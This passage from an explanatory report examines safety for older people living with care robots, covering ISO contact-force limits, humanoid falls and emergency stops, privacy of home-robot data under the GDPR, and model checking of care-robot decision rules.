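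The arm's effective mass is also uncertain. ISO lets engineers estimate it as half the mass of the moving parts, plus the full mass of any load, so 10 kg corresponds to an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and no load. The true value changes with the arm's pose and the direction of impact. Zanella and colleagues point out that the ISO estimate is too cautious in some poses and unsafe in others.

### Where the limits come from

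ISO wrote these limits for workplaces. It published them in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that share space with people, and moved them unchanged into ISO 10218-2:2025. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from the German accident insurers who began the research, explains that the tolerable strain is either the point where pressure becomes painful or the point where injury begins, meaning swelling or a small bruise, depending on how likely a collision is.

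Researchers at the University of Mainz measured the onset of pain in 100 healthy adults by pressing slowly on 29 points of the body. Zanella and colleagues trace the limits partly to these tests. But Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) write in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* that the limits and stiffness values came from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them in experiments on people. The Mainz tests could not confirm the doubling for brief impacts, because they involved no impacts.

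The Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, has since struck and pinched more than 100 volunteers with a pendulum and a pressure gauge. Behrens and Zimmermann used the results to calculate new stiffness values, and warn that combining new force limits with the old stiffness values would give wrong test results. DGUV expects the standards committees to take the new data into account in the next revision. Better evidence will then support the limits for factory workers, but the volunteers were again of working age.

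### Why the limits may not protect an 85-year-old

Zanella and colleagues consider pain a cautious limit because people normally feel pain before they are injured, but this is less certain in old age. In 2005, Lautenbacher and colleagues compared 20 people with an average age of 27 with 20 whose average age was about 71, and found that the older group felt pain at lower pressures. In 2017, Lautenbacher's group pooled many studies, which also covered heat and other stimuli, and found that pain thresholds rose with age. A permitted contact would hurt an older person whose threshold is lower, while a higher threshold would delay the pain that warns of injury. Someone with dementia may be unable to report pain at all.

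Older people's skin is another reason for caution. Shuster, Black and McVitie found in 1975 that skin loses about 1% of its collagen a year through adult life. At that rate, someone of 85 has little more than half as much as they had at 25. ISO's pressure limits also apply to objects pushing straight into the skin, not to a sleeve or a washcloth dragging along it.

Old bones break more easily, but direct contact within the limits is unlikely to break a hip. In 1995, Courtney and colleagues loaded donated thigh bones as a sideways fall would. Bones from donors with an average age of 74 broke at about 3,400 N, compared with 7,200 N for an average age of 33. Both figures are far above the 280 N limit. The greater danger is that the robot pushes the person over. Suppose a 60 kg woman stands with her weight 10 cm in front of the back edge of her heels. A steady push of about 50 N at a height of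 1.2 m tips her backwards unless she takes a step, and ISO permits 140 N of sustained force on the chest.

There is no recognised set of limits for frail people, and when ISO published ISO 13482 in 2014 it had no exhaustive injury data for any group. Until such data exist, a manufacturer can halve the permitted force, which also halves the permitted speed, but the factor of two would be a guess, and clinicians would have to help choose the factor. For standing users, the force that makes them lose their balance may be the stricter limit.

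### Lighter, softer, weaker, further away

Making the arm lighter is the most dependable improvement, because it helps even if every sensor fails. But halving the arm's mass from 10 to 5 kg raises the permitted speed by only a third, and a light arm may be too weak to steady anyone.

Padding acts as a second spring. A pad as soft as the chest halves the combined stiffness and raises the limit in our example from 0.63 to 0.89 m/s. The pad must compress by 11 mm to achieve this, so a thinner one would be fully compressed before the impact ended. Padding also spreads the force. Zanella and colleagues calculate that doubling a contact area of 1 cm² doubles the permitted speed where pressure is the limiting factor. The benefit is lost when the robot is holding a fork or a comb.

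Limiting motor torque restricts how hard the arm can keep pressing, but does little to reduce the initial impact, which comes from the arm's momentum. The torque limit must also take into account where the arm touches the person. A shoulder motor that can exert 98 N·m presses with 140 N at 70 cm from the joint and with 280 N at 35 cm, where an elbow might get caught. Many controllers make the arm behave like a spring that pulls towards its target. If a sleeve snags, the spring stretches and stores energy, and the arm may jump when the cloth comes free. Zanella and colleagues therefore review methods that limit the arm's speed, the energy it stores and how quickly it releases that energy.

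Stopping on contact is often too slow to limit the first peak in force. In the chest example, the force peaks about 28 milliseconds after the arm touches the person. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* cites experiments in which robots that stopped after detecting a collision did so too late to reduce the first peak much. Stopping does shorten the time a person is clamped, provided the arm then releases them instead of holding its position.

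Keeping a distance avoids contact altogether. Under ISO 13855, the standard for placing safeguards, the minimum distance is:

distance = approach speed × time to stop + an allowance for reaching past the sensor

The standard assumes that people walk at 1.6 m/s, so a robot that needs 0.3 seconds to stop must start braking when the person is about half a metre away, plus the allowance. This works well for a robot driving down a hallway.

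### When the task is contact

Distance rules cannot cover dressing, washing or lifting, and the speed formula covers only the approach. Once the person's hand is in the sleeve, engineers need limits on how hard the robot pulls, how quickly the force rises and how long it lasts.

A robot cannot lift a person within ISO's force limits. Holding up a 60 kg person takes about 590 N, more than four times the sustained force that ISO permits on the chest. Spread over 600 cm² of padded forearm, this force is only about 1 N/cm², so a limit on pressure makes more sense. The robot needs a minimum force as well as a maximum, because the person will slip if it presses too lightly.

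*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the findings of a study group at IEEE, the engineers' association. The group notes that the current standard for collaborative robots does not cover helping an older person out of bed. It counts support for older and disabled people among the highest-stakes uses of humanoids, which can also fall over, unlike a fixed arm.

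### Why cutting the power makes a humanoid fall

On most machines, the emergency stop is the safest control to use. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts power, while a category 2 stop halts it but leaves the power on. A fixed arm with brakes can use category 0 because it stays in place without power.

A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints and taking steps. Without power, its legs fold or it topples over. Locking the joints does not prevent a fall, because a rigid body on two small feet still falls once its weight moves beyond them. According to Prather and Keller, engineers must assume that a humanoid with all its brakes on is unstable.

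The average humanoid in the study group's survey is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. A 65 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor has a potential energy of 65 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 570 joules. If it falls on someone, only part of this energy reaches them. The robot's body and the person's keep the centre of mass from dropping the full 0.9 m, folding joints absorb some of the energy, the floor takes more if a knee or hand lands first, and a glancing blow transfers only part of the rest. But the chest limit corresponds to 1.6 joules, less than 0.3% of the total. After the fall, the robot may lie across the person with a weight of about 640 N.

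The harm a falling robot can do depends partly on its weight and covering. 1X's NEO weighs about 30 kg, so it would have about 265 joules of potential energy at the same height. Prather and Keller describe humanoids as covered in hard metal, carbon fibre or plastic, and mention only two exceptions, one of which is NEO.

### Stopping without falling

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to build a conventional emergency stop around a Unitree G1 humanoid at Siemens. When someone crosses a light beam, a safety controller sends the robot a wireless command to stand still. In a Siemens reference system for ordinary machines, two monitored switches finish the stop by cutting the power, and the whole chain has about seven dangerous failures per billion hours. The humanoid has no such switches, so its balancing software has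 to finish the stop. Nobody has established a failure rate for that software, and the team does not claim the complete system is certifiable.

The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to rest, and the worst-case total was about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 1.8 m in that time. Part of the delay is unavoidable because the robot has to put its foot down first if the command arrives mid-step, and stopping too abruptly could itself cause a fall. The team cut the connection in four different ways, three times each, and the robot stood still every time. These twelve successes are encouraging, but at 95% confidence the rate of falls could still be as high as about one in five stops.

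*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still reach a stable posture from its current state. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a controlled fall, which the robot switches to if an upright stop looks impossible, for example in the middle of a fast turn. In simulation, the robot stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states unlike those in its training and failed from about 6,500. A home robot should rarely run or jump, so its success rate may well be higher, but that would need to be tested separately. A controlled fall helps the person only if the robot can locate her and falls away from her.

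Another approach is for the robot to lower itself before it can fall. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. This reduces the height of a fall and suits a warehouse, but a care robot cannot kneel whenever its user approaches, especially not while she is holding its arm.

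### Standards for robots that balance

Prather and Keller's study group proposes grading humanoid robots by what they do when someone presses the emergency stop or the power fails. At the lowest level, the robot simply loses power. At higher levels, it brakes its joints, curls up, or looks around and moves to a safe position. At the highest level, the robot always moves so that a collapse would miss everyone nearby. This would be very hard to do while leaning over someone to fasten a button.

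The group suggests, as an example of a distance rule, that a humanoid should stop stepping when anyone comes within a radius equal to its own height. For an average model, this circle is more than 3 m across, as wide as many bedrooms. The group also found that nobody knows what contact limits should apply to humanoids, since ISO's figures assume a single arm on a stable base. Prather's slides, *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, rank stability as the top safety concern.

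China has nevertheless recommended a top speed in its first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a Beijing Daily article, gives it as 0.5 m/s near people. If the chest formula held for a whole walking robot of 66 kg, the limit would be about 0.35 m/s. The formula may not transfer to humanoids, but the result suggests that 0.5 m/s is too fast near frail people.

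ISO is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. In June 2026 ISO listed the standard as a committee draft under consultation. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for robots elsewhere. But the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 relies on wheelchair tests for stability, and Prather and Keller say these do not address robots that balance themselves or take steps. A company that wants to sell a walking care robot therefore has to devise its own tests for falls and justify them in the assurance case. It could avoid most of that work by using a wide, heavy wheeled base that stays upright when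 the power goes off.

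## Limiting what the robot sees, records and shares

A care robot has to detect a person's face to slow its arm near the face, and it has to monitor for falls to call for help after one. Engineers therefore have to protect privacy by working out which data each task needs and who should receive them, because removing every sensor would disable these safety functions.

### One day of data

Suppose an 82-year-old woman lives alone with a wheeled robot that reminds her to take her tablets, fetches things and watches for falls. It films as it drives, and its microphones stay on. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, write that 1X's humanoid recognises when someone is addressing it and so listens only when appropriate. But a robot's software has to process the sound in a room before it can tell whether anyone is talking to it.

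By the evening, the woman's robot has collected several kinds of data.

| Data | What they can reveal | Who might receive them |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Her body, her visitors, letters on the table | A remote operator, and the manufacturer, which may add them to a training dataset |
| Sound | Private conversations | The manufacturer or its speech-recognition supplier |
| Map of the flat | Where she sleeps and how to get in | The manufacturer and anyone with access to the app |
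| Medication log | Her illnesses and missed doses | Her daughter and her care provider |
| Times of her movements | Poor sleep or a possible infection, if she goes to the toilet often at night | Her care provider |

Health inferences can be wrong. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) warns that people may take a record of someone reaching for medicine as proof that they swallowed it. If a daughter sees "taken" in the log, she has no reason to ring, so a false entry is a safety hazard as well as a privacy problem.

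### Six ways to limit the data

The safest option is not to sense at all, because a picture that was never taken cannot leak. The owner of Isaac 1, a home robot from Weave Robotics, can physically disable its cameras, according to Yanko Design's *Weave’s $8,000 Isaac 1 Is the Home Robot That Dresses Like Furniture*. 1X promises "no go" zones that its robot will never enter, but the robot would miss a fall there. Older people in the Kyung Hee University survey most often wanted a robot to do safety checks in the bathroom, which is also where a camera intrudes most. A robot with its cameras covered should at least announce that it can no longer detect falls.

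Some robots can sense without images. The Shenzhen toileting robot has 15 sensors but no camera, because its makers wanted to protect users' privacy, so no software update or intruder can make it film someone on the toilet. 科技日报 also reports that it avoids obstacles equally accurately by day and night. However, sensors that detect an obstacle may not distinguish someone who has slumped forward from someone reaching for a slipper. A wearable device could fill part of this gap. The same article describes a vest whose motion sensors trigger airbags within 0.15 seconds when the wearer starts to fall. The vest then alerts relatives or a family doctor. It takes no pictures, but it only works if the person is wearing it when they get up at night.

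If the robot needs a camera, it can process the images itself. According to Matic Robots' *Privacy Policy*, all processing happens on the company's cleaning robot, and the company collects video or audio only when the owner authorises it for support. A care robot could send the message "fall in the hallway" without a picture. A daughter who receives this message then cannot check whether the alarm is real, and engineers cannot study footage of near misses. The robot may also miss more falls if its computer can run only a smaller, less accurate model.

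Blurring and deletion reduce what other people can learn from images. The Robot Report notes that 1X's robot can blur the faces of people it interacts with. This would not hinder a remote operator folding laundry, but an operator using the robot to feed someone needs to see the person's mouth and any sign of choking. Blurring also gives little anonymity to people in their own homes, because the company knows the address. Deleting recordings destroys evidence about accidents, so a reasonable compromise is for the robot to overwrite them after a few minutes unless it detects an impact or a fall.

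The company can also restrict who sees the images and for how long. When Weave's laundry robot cannot handle a garment, an employee takes over for five to ten seconds and can see through the cameras on its head and wrists, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*. If the user has to approve every remote session, nobody can look through the cameras when she is unconscious. Designers therefore need an emergency exception, with clear rules on who can use it.

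Finally, the robot can log every access to its data, including who looked, when and why. Logging barely reduces safety, but it does not stop anyone from looking. It deters misuse only if someone other than the person looking reads the log, such as the user or a relative she trusts.

### What older people accept

You and Zhou tested how much control people want over a medication log. Their 53 participants tried three versions of a prototype. One prompted them to confirm a dose before recording it, another recorded the dose automatically but offered an undo button, and the third was fully automatic. The fully automatic version interrupted participants less, but they rated it lower on autonomy, trust, transparency, dignity and satisfaction. They preferred automation that saved effort and still let them correct mistakes.

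All three versions used the same recognition process, so the ratings reflect control, not accuracy. Participants tried the prototype on set tasks and did not live with it for months. An undo button only helps someone who notices the mistake. If a woman with memory loss does not notice that "taken" was recorded by mistake, the robot may stop reminding her.

You and Zhou also interviewed 11 older adults. Their preferences varied with their privacy concerns, confidence with technology, how vulnerable they felt and how involved their carers were, so a single default is unlikely to suit everyone. The researchers recommend that the system ask for explicit confirmation before sharing data.

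People can also find a human carer intrusive. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, reviewed 248 publications and found that privacy was a major theme. Some of the literature suggests that a robot may intrude less than a person because it has no personal interest in what it sees. This is a good argument for a toileting robot without a camera, but it does not hold if a remote operator is watching.

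### What robot makers say about operators and training

The product page for 1X's humanoid robot, *NEO*, lists two wide-angle cameras, four microphones and a memory that retains information about the user. Owners have to consent each time a remote operator connects, but they can also steer the robot themselves from anywhere with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset. A son with his mother's password might therefore be able to look around her flat without asking her.

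1X, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), says it uses data from household tasks to improve the robot, does not sell these data or build a profile of the owner, and lets owners opt out of helping to improve the robot. But according to Ynetnews' *NEO*, the first buyers must agree to let employees see into their homes through the robot's cameras. Both accounts can be true if the opt-out covers training but not remote viewing. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) does not settle this, because it covers the website, orders and job applications but not what the robot records at home.

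Figure's *Privacy Policy* (2026) allows the humanoid robot maker to collect photos, videos and recordings of users and their surroundings, use them for research and product development, and share them with service providers. The policy treats any use of Figure's services as consent and has no specific rules for remote operators. Figure states that it does not knowingly collect data from anyone under 18, but it would be hard to keep a robot in a grandmother's living room from filming her grandchildren.

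Tau Robotics is more explicit about its terms. According to the Russian news site SecurityLab (2026), its humanoid cleans a flat in San Francisco for $30 while a human operator controls it, and residents cannot turn off the recording while it works. The Gadgeteer (2026) reports that Tau keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion, does not blur faces and takes a perpetual licence to use the recordings. The company does rule out facial recognition and selling the data. Tau offers cleaning, not care, but people who can no longer vacuum and have little money have the most reason to accept such terms.

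Tau admits that it cannot remove a customer's footage from a model already trained on it, and Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer who spoke to TechRadar, calls doing so "virtually impossible". The user therefore needs to decide whether to allow training on their footage before the company records anything.

TechRadar also asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a home robot learning from their data. Of the 870 who answered, 340 called it awful and a total breach of privacy, while 48 were happy to let the robot train in their home. Another 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot. The respondents chose to take part and the article does not give their ages, so the poll shows little about older people.

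### How household robots have exposed people

Some of the worst exposures happened without hacking. Reviewed's *Is my robot vac spying on me?* recounts how iRobot collected video in product testers' homes and sent it to contractors for labelling. In 2020 at least 15 sensitive images, including some of a woman on the toilet, ended up in contractors' Facebook groups. iRobot maintained that its agreement with the testers covered the labelling, but some testers felt they had not signed up for it. A promise not to sell data would not have prevented the leak, because the people who leaked the images had authorised access.

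Customers may also not know how long a company keeps recordings. Schneier points out in *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* that the manufacturer's privacy policy allows it, Ecovacs, to keep and use recordings that customers have deleted in the app.

Outsiders have also broken into robots. In 2024 the security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn showed that an attacker nearby could take over several Ecovacs models and use their cameras and microphones. In 2025 the security firm Alias Robotics found that a Unitree G1 humanoid was sending data to outside servers every five minutes without telling its user. An attacker who takes over a robot vacuum can watch and listen, but one who takes over a humanoid's remote controls could also move its arms. Security is therefore part of the safety case as well as a duty under the Cyber Resilience Act.

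### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has in almost identical form, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose. It is stricter about health data, which companies may process only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent or care by professionals with a duty of secrecy.

A medication log contains health data. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that even an online pharmacy order for non-prescription medicines counts as health data. Records of night-time trips to the toilet probably count too, once software uses them to look for illness. Treating use of a robot as consent, as Figure does, would not meet the requirement for explicit consent.

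The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. A daughter who checks on her mother through the robot's camera may therefore be exempt, but the manufacturer and the care provider are not.

Visitors and carers have usually not consented to the robot recording them. A company can sometimes rely on its legitimate interests to use ordinary images, such as those the robot needs to avoid hitting a guest, if those interests outweigh the guest's. Legitimate interests are not enough for health data, so the company will struggle to justify keeping a recording of a friend talking about her cancer. A paid carer's consent carries little weight if she could lose her job by refusing, and an agency that uses the footage to check her work is monitoring an employee.

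The company also has to tell people what it records. Cognite's *Humanoid Robot Demonstration Privacy Notice*, written for bystanders at a demonstration, lists video, sound and heat signatures and explains that the system blurs faces in stored logs. A similar notice by the front door would help, as would a visitor mode in which the robot keeps no images or sound.

The user's own consent is harder to establish if her capacity to make decisions varies. The GDPR leaves this question largely to national law. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults have capacity and requires any assessment to concern a specific decision at the time it has to be made. A woman with dementia may understand what a camera in the kitchen does but not what it means to grant a perpetual licence to train AI on her data, and she may follow the explanation in the morning but not in the evening.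 It makes sense to ask her about each use separately, at the time of day when she understands best, and to ask again later.

If an older woman lacks capacity for a decision, her daughter cannot consent for her just because they are related. The daughter needs legal authority, such as a lasting power of attorney, and has to act in her mother's best interests. The GDPR also allows a company to use health data to protect the vital interests of someone who cannot consent. That could justify sending paramedics an image after a fall, but not adding a year of footage to a training dataset.

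US privacy protection is patchier. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it usually does not apply to a robot bought directly from its manufacturer. TechRadar counted 20 states with data privacy laws in April 2025. Illinois has a strict law on biometric data, and Sony could not sell its AIBO robot dog there because the dog uses facial recognition.

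### Checking a privacy rule formally

Engineers can write a privacy rule in temporal logic just as they do a rule about movement. "The camera is off whenever the robot is in the bathroom" becomes:

□(in bathroom → ¬camera on)

A model checker can find violations, such as a fall alarm that restarts the camera. The proof covers the robot's location but not what its camera can see, so a robot that satisfies it could still film through an open bathroom door from the hallway.

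Privacy rules can also conflict with safety rules. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, studied a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs and adapts when the patient changes their consent. They wrote its requirements as SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns in the form "when X, do Y, unless Z". Two of the rules were, in plain English:

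- When the system has applied the consent profile for partial tracking, it must not track vital signs outdoors.
- When the task of tracking vital signs outdoors starts, the system must be carrying it out within 300 seconds.

Suppose a patient goes out at 10:00 and the task starts, so the system must be tracking her by 10:05. At 10:02, before tracking is under way, her new consent profile takes effect and bans it. If the ban lasts until she changes the profile again, the controller is blocked, because tracking her would violate her consent and not tracking her would break the monitoring rule.

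The researchers found the conflict with LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that translates the rules into logic and searches for a feasible situation in which one rule requires what another forbids. The tool reports that situation and the rules responsible. Ordinary tests could easily miss this conflict because it appears only if the patient's consent changes at a particular moment.

The tool cannot determine which rule should give way. Two requirements experts and the system's engineer discussed this. The engineer objected that turning off the sensors would defeat the system's main purpose. They agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits them, and they removed the restriction on outdoor tracking.

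This resolves the logical conflict at the patient's expense. She had withdrawn her agreement to outdoor tracking, and three technical specialists restored it with no patient taking part in the discussion. Anonymising the data may not protect her much either, since data from sensors on one known person are easy to link back to her. An alarm also depends on that link to identify who needs help.

A defeater, the "unless" part of a SLEEC rule, could resolve the conflict in her favour. The system would start outdoor tracking within 300 seconds unless her profile forbids it, in which case it would tell her that monitoring is off. A care robot that is supposed to watch for falls at night needs the same kind of rule for when its user turns off the bedroom camera. With the camera off, she might collapse without anyone noticing, and she needs to know this when she chooses the setting.

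## Checking the robot's decision rules before use

The conflict over outdoor tracking arose only if a patient changed her consent at a particular moment. A care robot's decision rules can contain similar faults, which testers may miss because they appear only when several events happen in a certain order. A model checker finds such faults by searching every order of events that a model of the robot allows.

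### A robot with three rules

Suppose a robot has three rules, in order of priority:

1. If the battery is low, charge it.
2. If a tablet is due, remind the person.
3. If an alarm is ringing, answer it.

At each step, the robot follows the first rule that applies. A need it has met is gone at the next step, unmet needs remain, and new ones can arise. The model has three facts, each true or false, so it has eight states.

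| Needs in this state | What the robot does | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| None | Waits | Any of the eight |
| Battery | Charges | None; tablet; alarm; tablet and alarm |
| Tablet | Reminds | None; battery; alarm; battery and alarm |
| Alarm | Answers | None; battery; tablet; battery and tablet |
| Battery and tablet | Charges | Tablet; tablet and alarm |
| Battery and alarm | Charges | Alarm; tablet and alarm |
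| Tablet and alarm | Reminds | Alarm; battery and alarm |
| All three | Charges | Tablet and alarm |

The engineers want the robot to answer every alarm eventually:

□(alarm → ◇answer)

In a run that breaks this property, an alarm rings for ever without an answer. Since there are only eight states, such a run must come back to a state it has already visited, so the checker looks for a loop. The table contains one, because "tablet and alarm" and "battery and alarm" can lead to each other:

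none → tablet and alarm → battery and alarm → tablet and alarm → …

The robot alternates between giving the reminder and charging, and never answers the alarm. If the engineers move the alarm to the top of the list, the robot answers it at once. But the checker then finds another loop, in which the robot alternates between answering alarms and charging, and never gives the reminder.

An engineer may object that a real battery would not run low after every reminder, and can add the assumption that a charged battery lasts at least two more steps. With the original priorities, the robot then charges, gives a reminder and has nothing left to do before the alarm, so the property holds. However, the proof now depends on that assumption, which may not hold for an old battery.

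A model checker treats as possible any behaviour that the model does not rule out. Dixon, in *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants*, gives the example of a robot that a person can send to the kitchen. If no rule covers the steps in which nobody sends the robot anywhere, the modelled robot can go to the kitchen by itself. Adding two rules makes it stay where it is in those steps.

Real models are much larger than this one. Each extra true-or-false fact doubles the number of possible states, so 20 facts give about a million.

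### Four properties in the Robot House

The University of Hertfordshire's Robot House is a three-bedroom suburban house with 59 sensors, which detect events such as someone opening the fridge or sitting on the sofa. To check the 31 default rules of the house's Care-O-bot, Webster and colleagues rewrote them in Brahms, a language for modelling people and machines that work together. NASA has used Brahms to model teams of astronauts and robots. Webster and colleagues then used a program to translate their Brahms model into the input language of SPIN, a model checker.

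The model covers one day from noon to 9 p.m. Every hour, the person can watch television, go to the living room or the kitchen, send the robot to either room, or do nothing. The team checked four properties:

- If the person sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If the person sends the robot to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If someone has sat on the sofa for an hour with the television on, and the robot has not yet offered to watch with them, it eventually comes over and offers.
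- If it is 5 p.m., the robot eventually registers that medicine is due.

SPIN found no violations. The result depends on how the modelled person behaves, so the team replaced that part of the model three times and checked the properties again.

| Model of the person | Activities to choose from | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 302,160 to 576,317 | 10 to 18 seconds |
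| Replay of a real person's log | None | 45,272 to 114,501 | 3 to 8 seconds |
| Logged activities in any order | 26 | 1.1 to 1.3 million | 104 to 111 seconds |
| Overlapping activities | 133 | 4.2 to 4.6 million | 14 to 15 minutes |

The log covered one person's stay of about four and a half days in the house and had 569 entries. It was too big for SPIN, so the team replayed only the first 21 hours. A replay contains no choices, so SPIN checks only a single run. Engineers can still compare the modelled robot's behaviour with what the real robot did in those hours, and any difference would point to an error in the model.

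In the version with 26 activities, the person can do them in any order but only one at a time. In the log, however, activities overlapped. For example, the resident had a meal and took medicine while sitting in the dining area. The team therefore made every combination in the log a separate activity, which gave 133 activities.

SPIN again found no violations in any of the three versions. This offers limited reassurance, because all the new activities came from one person and were inferred from the house's sensors. For instance, someone in bed was logged as asleep once the bedroom lamp had been off for five seconds. The modelled person also always accepts the robot's offer to watch television together, although a real person may well prefer to be left alone. Webster and colleagues describe the four properties as a small subset of the robot's requirements, sufficient as a proof of concept.

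*Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team had already checked the same four properties in an earlier version of the model, which had at least 652,573 states. That version also passed, but another model of the same household rules soon gave different results.

### The same rules with a doorbell

*The fridge door is open* (Dixon, Webster and colleagues) describes a translation of the rules, done by hand, for another model checker, NuSMV. Unlike the 2014 model, this one includes the, routines' priorities, which range from 0 to 90, and some routines stop when one with a higher priority becomes due. It also lets the sensors change at any moment, which the 2014 model did not, so the doorbell can ring while the fridge is open and someone is sitting down to watch television. The model has 130,593 reachable states,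 far fewer than the Brahms version, and each check took between 6 and 13 seconds.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the fridge is open and the robot has not yet reported it, the robot eventually goes to the living room and then reports it | False |
| The same, once the robot has selected this routine | True |
| If the person sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually gets there | False |
| The same, if the robot also selects this routine | False |
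| If someone is on the sofa with the television on, and the robot's goal of watching television has been off for at least an hour, the robot eventually comes to the sofa and offers to join them | False |
| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray goes up and the robot later records this | True |
| If the fridge alert becomes due while the robot is on its way to the kitchen, the robot breaks off the trip | True |

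The fridge alert has priority 60 and answering the doorbell has priority 70, so the robot may go to the front door instead of giving the alert. Once the alert has begun, nothing can interrupt it. A trip to the kitchen has priority 40 and can be interrupted, so the robot may set out but never arrive.

Dixon and colleagues could not prove any of the four earlier properties in the new model, although the kitchen and television properties had passed in the Brahms model. The rules had not changed, but in the Brahms model nobody rang the doorbell and only one routine could become due at a time. A proof about a robot's rules therefore depends on the household in the model, and it may not hold in a busier one.

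A property can be false even when the robot has no fault. For example, if the person shuts the fridge while the robot is at the front door, the robot has nothing left to report, but the run still breaks the property. An engineer has to read the run that the checker found and decide whether to change the rules, the property or the model.

That decision matters more for the five o'clock medicine reminder, which has priority 50 and can be interrupted, so both the doorbell and an open fridge take precedence over it. A short delay may be harmless, but the reminder should not wait indefinitely. A better property would require the robot to give it within 15 minutes, whatever else happens. The model is too coarse for many such deadlines, since it leaves out delays of a minute or less and counts the hour in the television property in 15-minute steps. Finer timing would make the model larger and slower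 to check.

The robot can also satisfy a property without doing what the person needs. For example, the fridge routine sends the robot to the living room wherever the person is. If she is in bed, the robot announces the open fridge door to an empty room, and the property still holds.

Dixon and colleagues used the priorities and interruption settings to predict all seven results correctly, so the checker only confirmed what these experts already understood. People can reason through 31 rules, but the method is likely to be more valuable for a robot with hundreds of rules, or after an update changes a few priorities.

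### Choosing a safe route for ALMI

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a robot is to complete a task. This is more useful than a yes-or-no answer when chance affects the outcome, as when a person may step into the hallway while the robot is passing through. The University of York models ALMI's tasks as Markov decision processes, which separate chance events from the robot's choices.

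*Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* (Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the route planner and its testing in simulation. The planner's map has 30 locations in a five-room home. Each link between neighbouring locations has a length and three probabilities: that the robot gets across (s), that it stays where it is for now (r), and that it fails and the mission ends (f).

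The planner works out two routes, the shortest and the one with the highest probability of success. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the probability that the robot eventually reaches its destination on each route, and the planner picks the better one. If the robot keeps trying whenever it has to wait, its probability p of eventually crossing one link satisfies:

p = s + r × p, so p = s/(s + f)

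Suppose s is 0.90, r is 0.08 and f is 0.02. Then p is 0.90/0.92, or about 97.8%, and a route with three such links has about a 93.6% probability of success. Waiting does not lower this probability, so a delivery still counts as a success if the robot takes an hour to bring a glass of water.

The planner also predicts where the person will walk and assigns a higher risk to the links she is likely to use. In one example, her predicted path crosses the robot's, and the robot's probability of success falls from 97% to 40%. A detour raises it to about 96%. If no move is safe enough, the robot waits or asks her to move to one of four places out of its way.

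Hamilton and colleagues simulated 25,000 missions at each of 11 levels of unpredictability, from 0 (the person moves as predicted) to 1. These are four of the levels:

| Unpredictability | Successful missions | Missions in which the robot asked the person to move | Most requests in one mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 45% | 5 |
| 0.3 | 98.6% | 54% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 95.9% | 51% | 6 |
| 1 | 88.5% | 24% | 1 |

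The failures include missions in which the robot waited for ten steps in a row, as well as accidents, so the success rate gives little idea of how often someone might get hurt.

The planner also assumes that the person cooperates and takes the shortest path to where the robot sends her. Even when her movements were fully predictable, the robot asked her to move in almost half the missions. For someone with a walking frame, getting up to let a robot pass may be the most dangerous part of the mission, but the planner ignores this risk. Engineers could add a penalty for each request, so that the robot would take a longer route or wait rather than disturb her.

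The team has since tested the approach on a real TIAGo, the wheeled robot with an arm that ALMI uses, in tasks that included fetching objects and helping with a simple meal. The idea of helping someone cook pasta came from work with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona, according to *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026).

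In *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots*, Stefanakos (2026) reports that the robot completed its missions and stayed safe even when people did not move exactly as predicted. Stefanakos gives no success rates, so the calculated probabilities cannot be compared with the results. The predictions mainly save time, and the robot relies on its onboard sensors to prevent collisions (Stefanakos, 2026). An assurance case should therefore use the planner's calculation as evidence that missions will succeed, but base the claim about collisions on tests of the sensors and brakes.

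### Sampling runs when there are too many to search

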